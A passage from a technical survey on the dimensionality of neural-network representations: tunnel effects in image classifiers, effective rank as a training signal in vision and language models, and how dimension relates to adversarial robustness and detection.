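| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | layer 20 | layer 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | layer 29 | layer 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | layer 17 | layer 17 |

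The boundary is sharp in VGG-19 but not in the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where the stricter threshold moves it by nine layers.

Masarczyk and colleagues measured dimension by counting the covariance eigenvalues above a thousandth of the largest one. This count leaves out a direction with 3% of the leading direction's standard deviation, although a probe could still use it. In the tunnels of the fully connected network and VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell to about ten, the number of categories, as neural collapse would predict. The count stayed higher in the ResNet and jumped at layer 29, near the end of a stage.

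They then took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted new probes to ten categories from CIFAR-100, which shares no categories with CIFAR-10. The probes' accuracy and the rank both dropped in the tunnel, and accuracy was usually highest at the last layer before it. This is weak evidence that either drop caused the other, because many properties change with depth.

Changing the number of training categories gives a better test. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-100 and fitted probes to CIFAR-10. With fewer training categories, the tunnel was longer and accuracy on CIFAR-10 began to fall at an earlier layer, but the size of the shift varies a great deal. In VGG-19, the tunnel began at layer 8 after training on 30 categories of CIFAR-100 and at layer 9 after training on all 100. That one-layer shift is no larger than the difference between two of their results for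 all 100 categories, which put the start at layers 8 and 9. In ResNet-34 trained on CINIC-10, the tunnel began at layer 9 with three or five categories and at layer 17 with all ten.

Adding depth to the fully connected networks only lengthened the tunnel, which always began at layer 4. Shorter VGGs reached about the same accuracy as VGG-19 if they were at least as deep as its extractor. The tunnel layers still matter in a network that has them. Although their weights change little during training, resetting them to their initial values lowered accuracy considerably. The rank in the deeper layers of VGG-19 fell to near the number of categories within the first 75 updates, so a low rank appears long before the network classifies well.

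### What weakens the tunnel

*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested how general the effect is with 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes. Most of the networks were trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The study tested each network on eight other image datasets.

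They also changed the definition of the tunnel, because the old one depends only on accuracy on the original task. In one 17-layer VGG, the 95% rule put the start at layer 14, but accuracy on new data began to fall at layer 9. Harun and colleagues instead compare the last hidden layer with the best layer for the new data:

retained performance = 100 × (accuracy at the last hidden layer) / (accuracy at the best layer)

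A value of 100% means there is no tunnel. On average over the eight image sets, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80% and four retained at least 95%. The table gives the average for several comparisons.

| Comparison | First network retains | Second network retains |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation, then random crops and flips | 64% | 78% |
| VGG with 11 layers, then 17 | 89% | 69% |
| VGG with pooling in all five stages, then without it in the first two (32-pixel images) | 65% | 84% |
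| 17-layer VGG, then ResNet-18 | 77% | 67% |
| 11-layer VGG, then ResNet-34 | 87% | 63% |

The first three rows give cleaner comparisons than the last two, which Harun and colleagues use to study the size of the first filter and the number of parameters per training image. The last two rows each compare different architectures, so they cannot isolate either variable.

In a separate test, they divided a fixed total of 10,000 images into 10, 50 or 100 categories. More categories greatly weakened the tunnel, while raising the number of images per category from 100 to 700 had much less effect. The number of categories also mattered most for retained performance in a statistical model of all the results. This fits the simplest explanation of the tunnel, since a network that separates 100 categories must keep more distinctions than one that separates ten. Random crops may instead help by showing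 the network more varied examples of each category.

Image size mattered less for retained performance. Going from 32 to 64 pixels made no detectable difference, and going to 224 had a small effect. Larger images had a clearer benefit on a second measure, which subtracts chance from accuracy on the old and new data and multiplies the results. But that measure also rises if larger images make every task easier.

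Harun and colleagues then examined eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet, with or without labels. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had a weak one. Yet Ansuini and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension falls about tenfold towards the output in the ImageNet ResNets they measured. A steep fall in this estimate therefore does not reliably predict that the late layers will transfer badly. Poor transfer from late layers is well established only for networks trained on small images or few categories.

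The two studies also found different results for networks that learn one task after another. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five categories of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five. Replacing the tunnel from the first task with the one from the second left accuracy on the first task at about 92%, so the tunnel seemed to compress any input in the same way. Harun and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 categories from ImageNet-100, and the swap lowered accuracy from 64% to 38%. With more categories, the late layers apparently learn something specific to those categories.

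A later paper by Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), reports that layers with stronger neural collapse are better at detecting inputs that belong to no known category, while layers with weaker collapse transfer better. Tight clusters make it easier to detect an input that falls between them, but they preserve fewer differences for a new classifier to use. The proposed method therefore uses separate layers for the two tasks. For transfer, it adds an entropy term that keeps the encoder's representations spread out, and for detection, it forces collapse in a later projection whose fixed weights form a regular simplex.

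### Collapse without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels, so no fixed set of categories determines what information the network can discard. In a common version, the network learns to give similar vectors to two copies of the same image that differ in, for example, crop and colour. A network that maps every image to the same vector would achieve this perfectly. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR prevent this by pushing the vectors of different images apart. Others, such as VICReg, train the network to produce vectors whose coordinates vary across images and are uncorrelated with each other.

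A network can avoid this complete collapse and still leave many directions unused, which researchers call dimensional collapse. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent, LeCun and Tian, 2021) traces it to two causes in linear networks. The first is strong augmentation. If the alterations change an image more along some direction than images differ from each other along it, training shrinks the weights for that direction. For instance, strong random colour changes encourage a network to ignore colour, which makes it worse at telling flowers apart, though not at recognising cars.

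The second cause requires at least two layers and can act even when the alterations are mild. Larger singular values of the layers' weights grow faster, so the gap between them and the small ones widens. Garrod and colleagues describe a similar effect in deep classifiers, so it results from stacking layers rather than from labels.

### Effective rank as a substitute for labels

If unused directions harm transfer, counting the used ones might help identify which training run went well. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) proposes choosing the run with the highest effective rank. The networks have an encoder, which people keep for later tasks, and a projector, a few extra layers that people discard after training. RankMe computes effective rank with Roy and Vetterli's formula from the projector's output for 25,600 training images, whereas quality is usually tested with a linear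 probe on the encoder's output.

Garrido and colleagues trained 110 networks on ImageNet with five self-supervised methods and tested them on ImageNet and ten other datasets. Within a method, networks with a higher effective rank generally had higher probe accuracy. Choosing training settings by rank instead of with ImageNet labels lowered accuracy on the encoder's output by less than half a percentage point on average.

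Their theoretical argument relies on the fact that a linear probe can raise the rank of its input by at most one, through its constant term. With 100 equally common categories, the target matrix has one column per category, with a 1 for each image in that category and a 0 for every other image, so its 100 singular values are equal. A probe on representations of rank 9 has output of rank at most 10, which leaves at least 90% of the targets' sum of squares as error.

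This limit applies to squared error but not to accuracy. Garrod and Keating's circle of class means, for example, needs only two directions for any number of categories. Garrido and colleagues' statement that the highest possible training accuracy increases with rank is therefore too strong, although low rank does make classification harder for a linear probe because the categories crowd together.

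High rank does not guarantee quality either. A function that assigned each image an unrelated random vector would have nearly the highest possible effective rank but would be useless for new images. Garrido and colleagues observed milder cases, including some full-rank networks that performed poorly. On a dataset of car models, the best VICReg network was not the one with the highest rank. They describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance and advise comparing only runs of the same method.

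How well effective rank predicts a speech model's performance depends on the task. In *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models with different batch sizes and different shares of masked audio. They computed the effective rank of all the vectors each model produced from about an hour of speech. After 50,000 training steps, effective rank correlated at −0.90 with the final word error rate on English speech from the training source, compared with −0.30 for the training loss.

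For Basque speech, the correlation between rank and error was −0.89 at 50,000 steps but −0.003 at 200,000. By then the models' error rates differed by at most 2.8 percentage points, which left little variation to predict. For speaker recognition, the correlation at 200,000 steps was 0.58, so models with a higher rank tended to make more errors. Most of these models also performed almost equally well, which makes the sign uncertain. Effective rank seems better for identifying poor training runs than for ranking good ones.

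### Lower intrinsic dimension and higher effective rank

Mordacq and colleagues recommend choosing the network with the lowest dimension as measured by IdEst, their spanning-tree estimator. They compared 33 pretrained image encoders, including several trained to match images with captions. On ImageNet, linear-probe accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.74 with IdEst and 0.49 with effective rank. The correlation with IdEst was also strong when they measured dimension on ImageNet and accuracy on other datasets.

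The two correlations can't be compared fairly, because Mordacq and colleagues computed effective rank on the representations that the probe uses, and the width of those representations limits the rank and differs between architectures. They acknowledge this and point to DINOv3 ViT-7B, whose rank is an outlier although its accuracy is close to that of a smaller version. The correlation with IdEst has a weakness too, because the 33 encoders differ in size and training data, which could affect both dimension and accuracy.

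Choosing among runs of one method removes most of these differences. Each rule selected one network from all the settings tried, and the table shows that network's accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy on five other datasets.

| Method | ImageNet range | Highest effective rank | Lowest IdEst | Other data, highest effective rank | Other data, lowest IdEst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 37.5–69.1% | 69.1% | 65.5% | 62.9% | 65.0% |
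| DINO | 48.4–69.1% | 63.6% | 65.5% | 63.8% | 62.4% |
| I-JEPA | 49.0–66.5% | 61.9% | 66.4% | 59.5% | 60.0% |

Both rules avoid the worst networks, but neither is better in every case. For VICReg and DINO, the rule that does better on ImageNet does worse on the other datasets. For I-JEPA, IdEst does better on both ImageNet and the other datasets. Dimensional collapse may be less of a concern for I-JEPA because it predicts the representations of hidden parts of an image.

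The two measures can both be correct because they describe different properties. The closed curve with 50 frequencies has a true dimension of 1 and an effective rank of 100. Similarly, Mordacq and colleagues found that IdEst fell and effective rank rose as DINO trained. They suggest that a good representation varies in few ways but bends through many directions, so a large gap between the two values could indicate curvature.

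Clusters could also contribute to the gap, as they may to the opposite correlations in supervised classifiers. IdEst uses 50,000 images, about 50 per ImageNet category. If similar images form clusters, most edges of the spanning tree join images in the same cluster. Tighter, better-separated clusters could then lower IdEst and raise effective rank, but nobody has tested this on these encoders.

The two claims are therefore compatible as descriptions of a good representation, but they conflict as rules for choosing a network whenever they select different ones. The theory does not settle which rule to follow, because the covering argument behind IdEst has a gap in the step that extends it to new images, and the rank argument bounds only squared error.

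### High dimension in models of visual cortex

Neuroscientists use image networks as models of the brain's visual areas. They fit a linear regression from a layer's activations to recorded brain responses and test its predictions on images left out of the fit. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) compared many networks and layers in this way, measuring dimension by the participation ratio. Representations with a higher participation ratio tended to better predict both electrode recordings in monkeys and brain scans of people.

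High-dimensional representations also worked better for learning new categories of images, which agrees with Sorscher and colleagues' theory of learning from a few examples. As with RankMe, the finding is compatible with a low intrinsic dimension. Predicting brain responses is also a linear task, so it should favour representations with many independent directions to combine.

### Effective rank during language-model training

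Language models perform many tasks without a separate classifier, so researchers can track dimension and performance through a single training run. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* for OLMo-2 and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They measured dimension using the last token's vector in the last layer for about 10,000 texts. They call their measure RankMe but apply the formula to the centred covariance matrix, so it is the exponential of matrix entropy.

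The rank went through three phases while the training loss fell almost steadily:

- During the first steps, as the learning rate increased, the rank dropped quickly. The models produced repetitive text that ignored the context.
- The rank then grew two- to threefold. The models' predictions came to resemble those of a program that looks up the longest matching sequence of words in the training data, and the resemblance peaked near the end of this phase.
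- Finally, variance became concentrated in the leading directions and the rank fell. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly in this phase, while accuracy on multiple-choice science questions had improved in the previous phase too.

The phases also appeared in intermediate layers. The largest OLMo-2 model that Li and colleagues followed showed signs of further expansion and compression later in training, so the phases are not a strict sequence.

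A small linear model reproduces the pattern and suggests a cause. It has fewer feature dimensions than possible tokens, and some tokens are much more common than others. Training first separates the common tokens and aligns the features with the output weights. It then enlarges the differences between common tokens, which raises the rank. When the rare tokens begin to separate, no dimensions are free, so the model reuses existing ones. Each singular value grows in proportion to its current size, so the largest grows most and the rank falls. Making all tokens equally common, or providing enough dimensions for all of them, removes the final compression.

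Directions with little variance can still matter for a task when the rank falls. Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in OLMo-2 7B, and its accuracy on the science questions fell from 97% to 16%, which is below chance. When they removed only those ten, accuracy stayed at 97%.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, found the same rise and later fall in a model with 254 million parameters. They also trained copies of it on artificial data before any ordinary text. The copy trained first on formal logical proofs had the lowest rank in the compression phase and the highest average accuracy on 17 language tasks, 87% compared with 77% for the model trained only on text. Selecting the model with the highest rank would therefore have missed the most accurate one. However, the researchers ran each condition only once at full length. They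 also kept only tasks on which at least one model with artificial pretraining had reached 80%, which may favour those models.

### Effective rank after pretraining

Developers usually continue training a language model after it has learned to predict text. Li and colleagues tracked the rank through three such stages in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1. The rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and rose further during direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model is rewarded when a program confirms that its answer is correct.

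They associate the first increase with poorer performance on unfamiliar data. In their experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B on one collection of conversations, starting from successively later points in pretraining. Later starting points had a higher rank and gave a lower loss on new conversations from the same collection, but not on a different collection. The experiment varied the length of pretraining, so it doesn't show that the increase in rank during fine-tuning did any harm.

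For reinforcement learning, they measured how often at least one of k sampled answers to a competition mathematics problem was correct. If the model produces N answers and c are correct, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

If only five of N = 512 answers are correct, pass@16 is 15% but pass@256 is 97%. Pass@k at high k therefore counts solutions that the model finds only rarely. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better than before at k = 16 and worse at k = 256. It had become more reliable on some problems but no longer found rare solutions to others. Li and colleagues link this narrower range of answers to the lower rank, though they describe their findings as mainly correlational.

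A network can also lose rank on two kinds of data while its performance improves on one and worsens on the other. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-0.6B to forecast numerical series such as sensor readings. They measured rank as Li and colleagues did, averaged it over all layers and excluded the first token because its activations are extreme. On text, the rank fell from about 165 to 25 and the model became much worse at predicting words. On numerical series, the rank fell from about 50 to 27 as the forecasts improved. However, the rank on numerical series rose in the middle layers, which reflects a shift of variation from the outer layers that the average does not show.

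## Dimension and robustness to perturbed inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. For small colour photographs, attackers are commonly allowed to change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, which people barely notice. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change within this limit. Researchers cannot test every change, so they estimate robust accuracy by running a set of strong attacks. The estimate is too high if a better attack exists.

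Some theories attribute this weakness to the high dimension of the data, and others to that of the hidden representations. A recent proposal concerns the dimension of a class's confident set, which contains all possible inputs, including meaningless noise, that a network assigns to the class with high confidence.

The input dimension, which simply counts the pixel values, is different again. It is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

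### Why more directions can allow a smaller step

Over a short distance, a network's score for a class changes almost linearly, and it changes fastest along its gradient. An attacker limited to a random fraction f of the input directions can follow only the part of the gradient that lies within them. That part is about √f times as long as the full gradient, so the attack needs a step about 1/√f times as long, or ten times as long for 1% of the directions. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) likewise reports that adversarial examples for ImageNet images were harder to find when the attacker could use a smaller share of the input dimensions.

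Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, start from the data dimension instead. They study a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest training example. Let ℓ be the true dimension at an input, which they call the local intrinsic dimension, so that the share of the data within a distance r grows as r^ℓ. If the nearest neighbour is at distance t and the k-th nearest at distance x, the two balls hold 1 and k points, so (t/x)^ℓ is about 1/k. To become the nearest, the k-th neighbour must move towards the input by a fraction of its distance equal to

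δ = 1 − t/x ≈ 1 − (1/k)^(1/ℓ)

For the 100th neighbour, this is 60% in five dimensions, 21% in 20 and 4.5% in 100. Because neighbour distances are nearly equal in high dimension, a small step can change the order of the neighbours. *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to attacks that move the input itself.

The formula gives a typical value, not a guarantee. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (Furon, 2020) derives the full distribution of δ. The result contradicts a theorem in the other 2020 paper that any slightly larger step is certain to succeed. For the 100th neighbour, a step of about the size the formula gives succeeds only 37% of the time. The derivation assumes a very large dataset, independent distances and a power law close to the input. The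 predicted distribution fitted closely on six large collections of vectors. In two of them, which hold a ResNet-50's representations of ImageNet and CIFAR images, ℓ was often above 30.

The argument also assumes that the attacker can move a point in any direction in the space where the classifier measures distances. If that space is a hidden layer, there may be small steps that no small change to the pixels can produce. The argument also doesn't account for labels. If the nearest 1,000 neighbours all belong to one class, reordering them doesn't change the predicted class. The distance between classes therefore matters too, and Konz and Mazurowski found that networks were less robust when images with different labels could be very similar, as in their medical datasets.

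### The gap between data dimension and input dimension

Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and training data do not determine how a classifier should behave in the remaining directions. Suppose one class lies near (1, 0) and the other near (−1, 0). The rule "x + 10y is positive" separates them perfectly. To change a point's predicted label, an attacker must move it by about 1 in the x direction but only about 0.1 in the y direction.

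Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks that have trained to convergence. Their data form clusters that vary in d directions within a D-dimensional input space, and each cluster also has a small random offset in all D directions. The network learns to use these offsets to separate the clusters, which gives an attacker something to exploit outside the data's own directions. Write g for the gap D − d. With offsets as large as the assumptions allow, and leaving out constants, some change of label requires no coordinate to move by more than

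√(d·log g / g)

This goes to zero as the gap grows, although the total length of the change levels off. The proof also requires the cluster centres to be nearly perpendicular.

Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to MNIST digits, which raises the input dimension but leaves the distances between images unchanged. Smaller changes were then enough to fool the network. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in images with 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The networks became more vulnerable at higher resolution, although the TwoNN estimate of the data dimension rose only from 29 to 31. Part of this added vulnerability arises because the attack limits the change to each pixel. The largest images have 25 times as many pixels as the smallest, so the same limit per pixel allows a total change five times as large in Euclidean distance.

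Their simulations also seem to contradict Amsaleg and colleagues. Raising the data dimension made networks more robust when the input dimension was fixed at 2,000. But neither result isolates the effect of data dimension, because the distance between clusters in the simulated data grows with the data dimension, and Amsaleg and colleagues measure the perturbation relative to the distances between points.

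Other theories hold that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, review one such result for inputs in a unit cube. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, then a random member of that class is either misclassified or within a distance ε of an adversarial example with probability at least

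1 − U·exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform spread. If the class fills the cube evenly, U is 1 and the bound is already 99.3% at ε = 1. But if each of 3,072 coordinates is limited to half of its range, U is at least 2³⁰⁷². The bound then guarantees nothing until ε² exceeds about 676, while the average squared distance between two random points in the cube is only 512.

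Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy small regions, and smaller ones at higher resolution. Adversarial attacks still became easier as resolution rose, across a range of architectures. The researchers leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

### The inputs that a network confidently accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that the important dimension is that of the confident set, which they call a perceptual manifold. For a class c, it contains every input in the unit cube to which the network gives a probability above 0.9:

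{x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

They sample it by starting from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that most increases log p(c | x). They clip the pixel values to between 0 and 1 after each step and stop once p(c | x) passes 0.9. They collect up to a million samples and compute the participation ratio and the TwoNN estimate.

| Inputs, 32 × 32 pixels | Participation ratio | TwoNN |
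|---|---|---|
| Real images of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | 20–24 |
| Confident sets of the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |
| Confident sets of an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Confident set of CLIP for "a photo of a cat" | 2,650 | at least 412 |

For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the participation ratio was above 135,000 at the full input size of 150,528 pixel values. It was just as high for a caption of random letters. The TwoNN values for confident sets are lower bounds because they were still rising logarithmically with sample size at a million samples.

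Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional confident sets by both measures, and a smaller comparison on ImageNet showed the same trend for the participation ratio. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the sets for horses, dogs and deer had participation ratios between 80 and 140. Samples from these sets were recognisable as those animals, while samples from high-dimensional sets looked like noise.

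They explain the correlation by distance. A set that extends in more directions fills more of the input space, so any image is closer to it. In their simplified model, the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position in a D-dimensional cube. The ellipsoid does not extend in the other D − d directions. Each of these adds 1/6 on average to a point's squared distance from the ellipsoid, so the expected squared distance is at least (D − d)/6.

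### What the correlation shows about cause

The confident set has the same true dimension, 3,072, in all of these networks. Their outputs change continuously with the input, so if the probability is above 0.9 for one image, it stays above 0.9 for all sufficiently similar images. The set therefore extends at least slightly in every direction. The differences between networks are in the set's shape, or in which parts of it the sampling method reaches.

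The same reasoning complicates the comparison with real images. People still recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise, so the set of all images that people would call cats is also full-dimensional. The figures of 10 and 24 describe real photographs, while 250 and 150 describe inputs an algorithm constructed from noise.

The starting noise also affects the result. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and a million noise images have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The ordinary network's value is almost the same, at 3,060, which suggests that tiny changes to the noise were enough to make the network confident and that the samples kept the spread of the noise. This reveals a weakness in the network, but it also means that the participation ratio partly measures how far the algorithm had to move from the starting noise. Salvatore and colleagues' second finding, that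 confident sets of lower dimension lie farther from random images, is therefore not independent evidence.

The threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for robust networks, which typically give the right class 60–70% probability on test images, while ordinary networks often give it more than 95%. The confident set of a robust network therefore excludes many of the real images that the network classifies correctly. Some of the fall in dimension could come from this lower confidence. Setting each network's threshold according to its confidence on real images would test this.

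A network can have a high-dimensional confident set and still be robust. Suppose a classifier uses only average brightness to separate very dark photographs, which average 0.1, from very bright ones, which average 0.9. An attacker would have to shift the average by 0.4, but the limit of 8/255 allows a shift of only 0.03, so no attack within it succeeds. Starting from noise, the sampling method would reach either class by brightening or darkening all pixels together. This removes variation along only one direction, so the participation ratio would stay above 3,000.

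The ellipsoid model is also of little use for understanding the most robust networks. Reducing the dimension from 250 to 20 raises the squared distance by only 8%, from 470 to 509. The largest change an attacker may make to a CIFAR-10 image has a squared length of about 3, which is far too small to cover either distance. In practice, attacks succeed against these networks, partly because an attacker only needs another class to score highest, not to reach 90%.

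A simpler explanation of the correlation is that robust training makes a network's output less sensitive to small changes in any input. An attack would then have to change a photograph more, and noise would have to move further to reach a confident set. None of the 18 networks was trained to lower this dimension. Showing that dimension itself matters would require lowering it while keeping sensitivity and confidence the same.

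### Local dimension as a warning sign

If adversarial examples lie outside the directions in which the data varies, their neighbours might help detect them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argue that an adversarial example has neighbours from several classes, which together spread in more directions than one class does. They used the MLE to estimate the dimension around an input at every layer of a network, based on the distances to its nearest neighbours among 100 normal images. They then used logistic regression on the estimates from all layers to classify the input as adversarial or not.

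The table compares this detector with a combination of two earlier ones on the strongest of the five attacks. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial example above a random normal or noisy image.

| Images | Local dimension | Earlier detectors combined |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.9% | 93.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 97.6% | 90.7% |

A detector trained only on the simplest attack still scored 93% against the strongest one on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues also designed an attack to lower the estimated dimension while fooling the network, and it failed at least 95.7% of the time.

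These tests used the attacks' default settings, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge may not be the strongest, and Ma and colleagues left attacks that aim for high confidence to future work. Later in 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that such attacks evade the detector even when the attacker ignores it. This is probably because, in the late layers, a confidently misclassified input lies well inside the region occupied by the wrong class, where its neighbours look normal. The failure of the specially designed attack was also weak evidence that the detector was safe. Such an attack follows the gradient of the dimension estimate computed from the input's current neighbours, but evading detection may require moving the input near different ones.

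### Corruptions and attacks

Robustness to ordinary damage, such as blur or random noise, can change in the opposite direction from robustness to attacks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, call the two average-case and worst-case robustness. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with an extra loss term that controls class selectivity. For each unit, selectivity compares its mean activation for its preferred class, a, with its mean activation for the other classes, b:

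selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

It is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

Leavitt and Morcos found that networks with lower selectivity had a higher representation dimension in their early layers, measured as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. A nonlinear estimate gave similar results. Reducing selectivity raised ResNet-18's accuracy on damaged Tiny ImageNet images from 13.5% to 17%, but made the network easier to attack. A higher dimension in the early layers thus accompanied better average-case robustness but worse worst-case robustness.

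Leavitt and Morcos subtracted the activations for normal images from those for versions altered by attacks or ordinary damage, and measured the dimension of the differences. In the early layers, attacks changed the activations along more directions than ordinary damage did, and both changed them along more directions in networks with low selectivity. They suggest that spreading information over many units dilutes random damage but gives an attacker more directions to use.

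However, the extra loss term acts on selectivity, which changes other things besides dimension. Networks with low selectivity also had a larger input-output Jacobian, so small changes to an image changed their outputs more, which could make them easier to attack whatever their dimension. Leavitt and Morcos cite earlier studies that give more direct evidence. In those studies, penalties that favour low-rank weights and representations improved robustness to attacks, although such penalties can also reduce a network's sensitivity.
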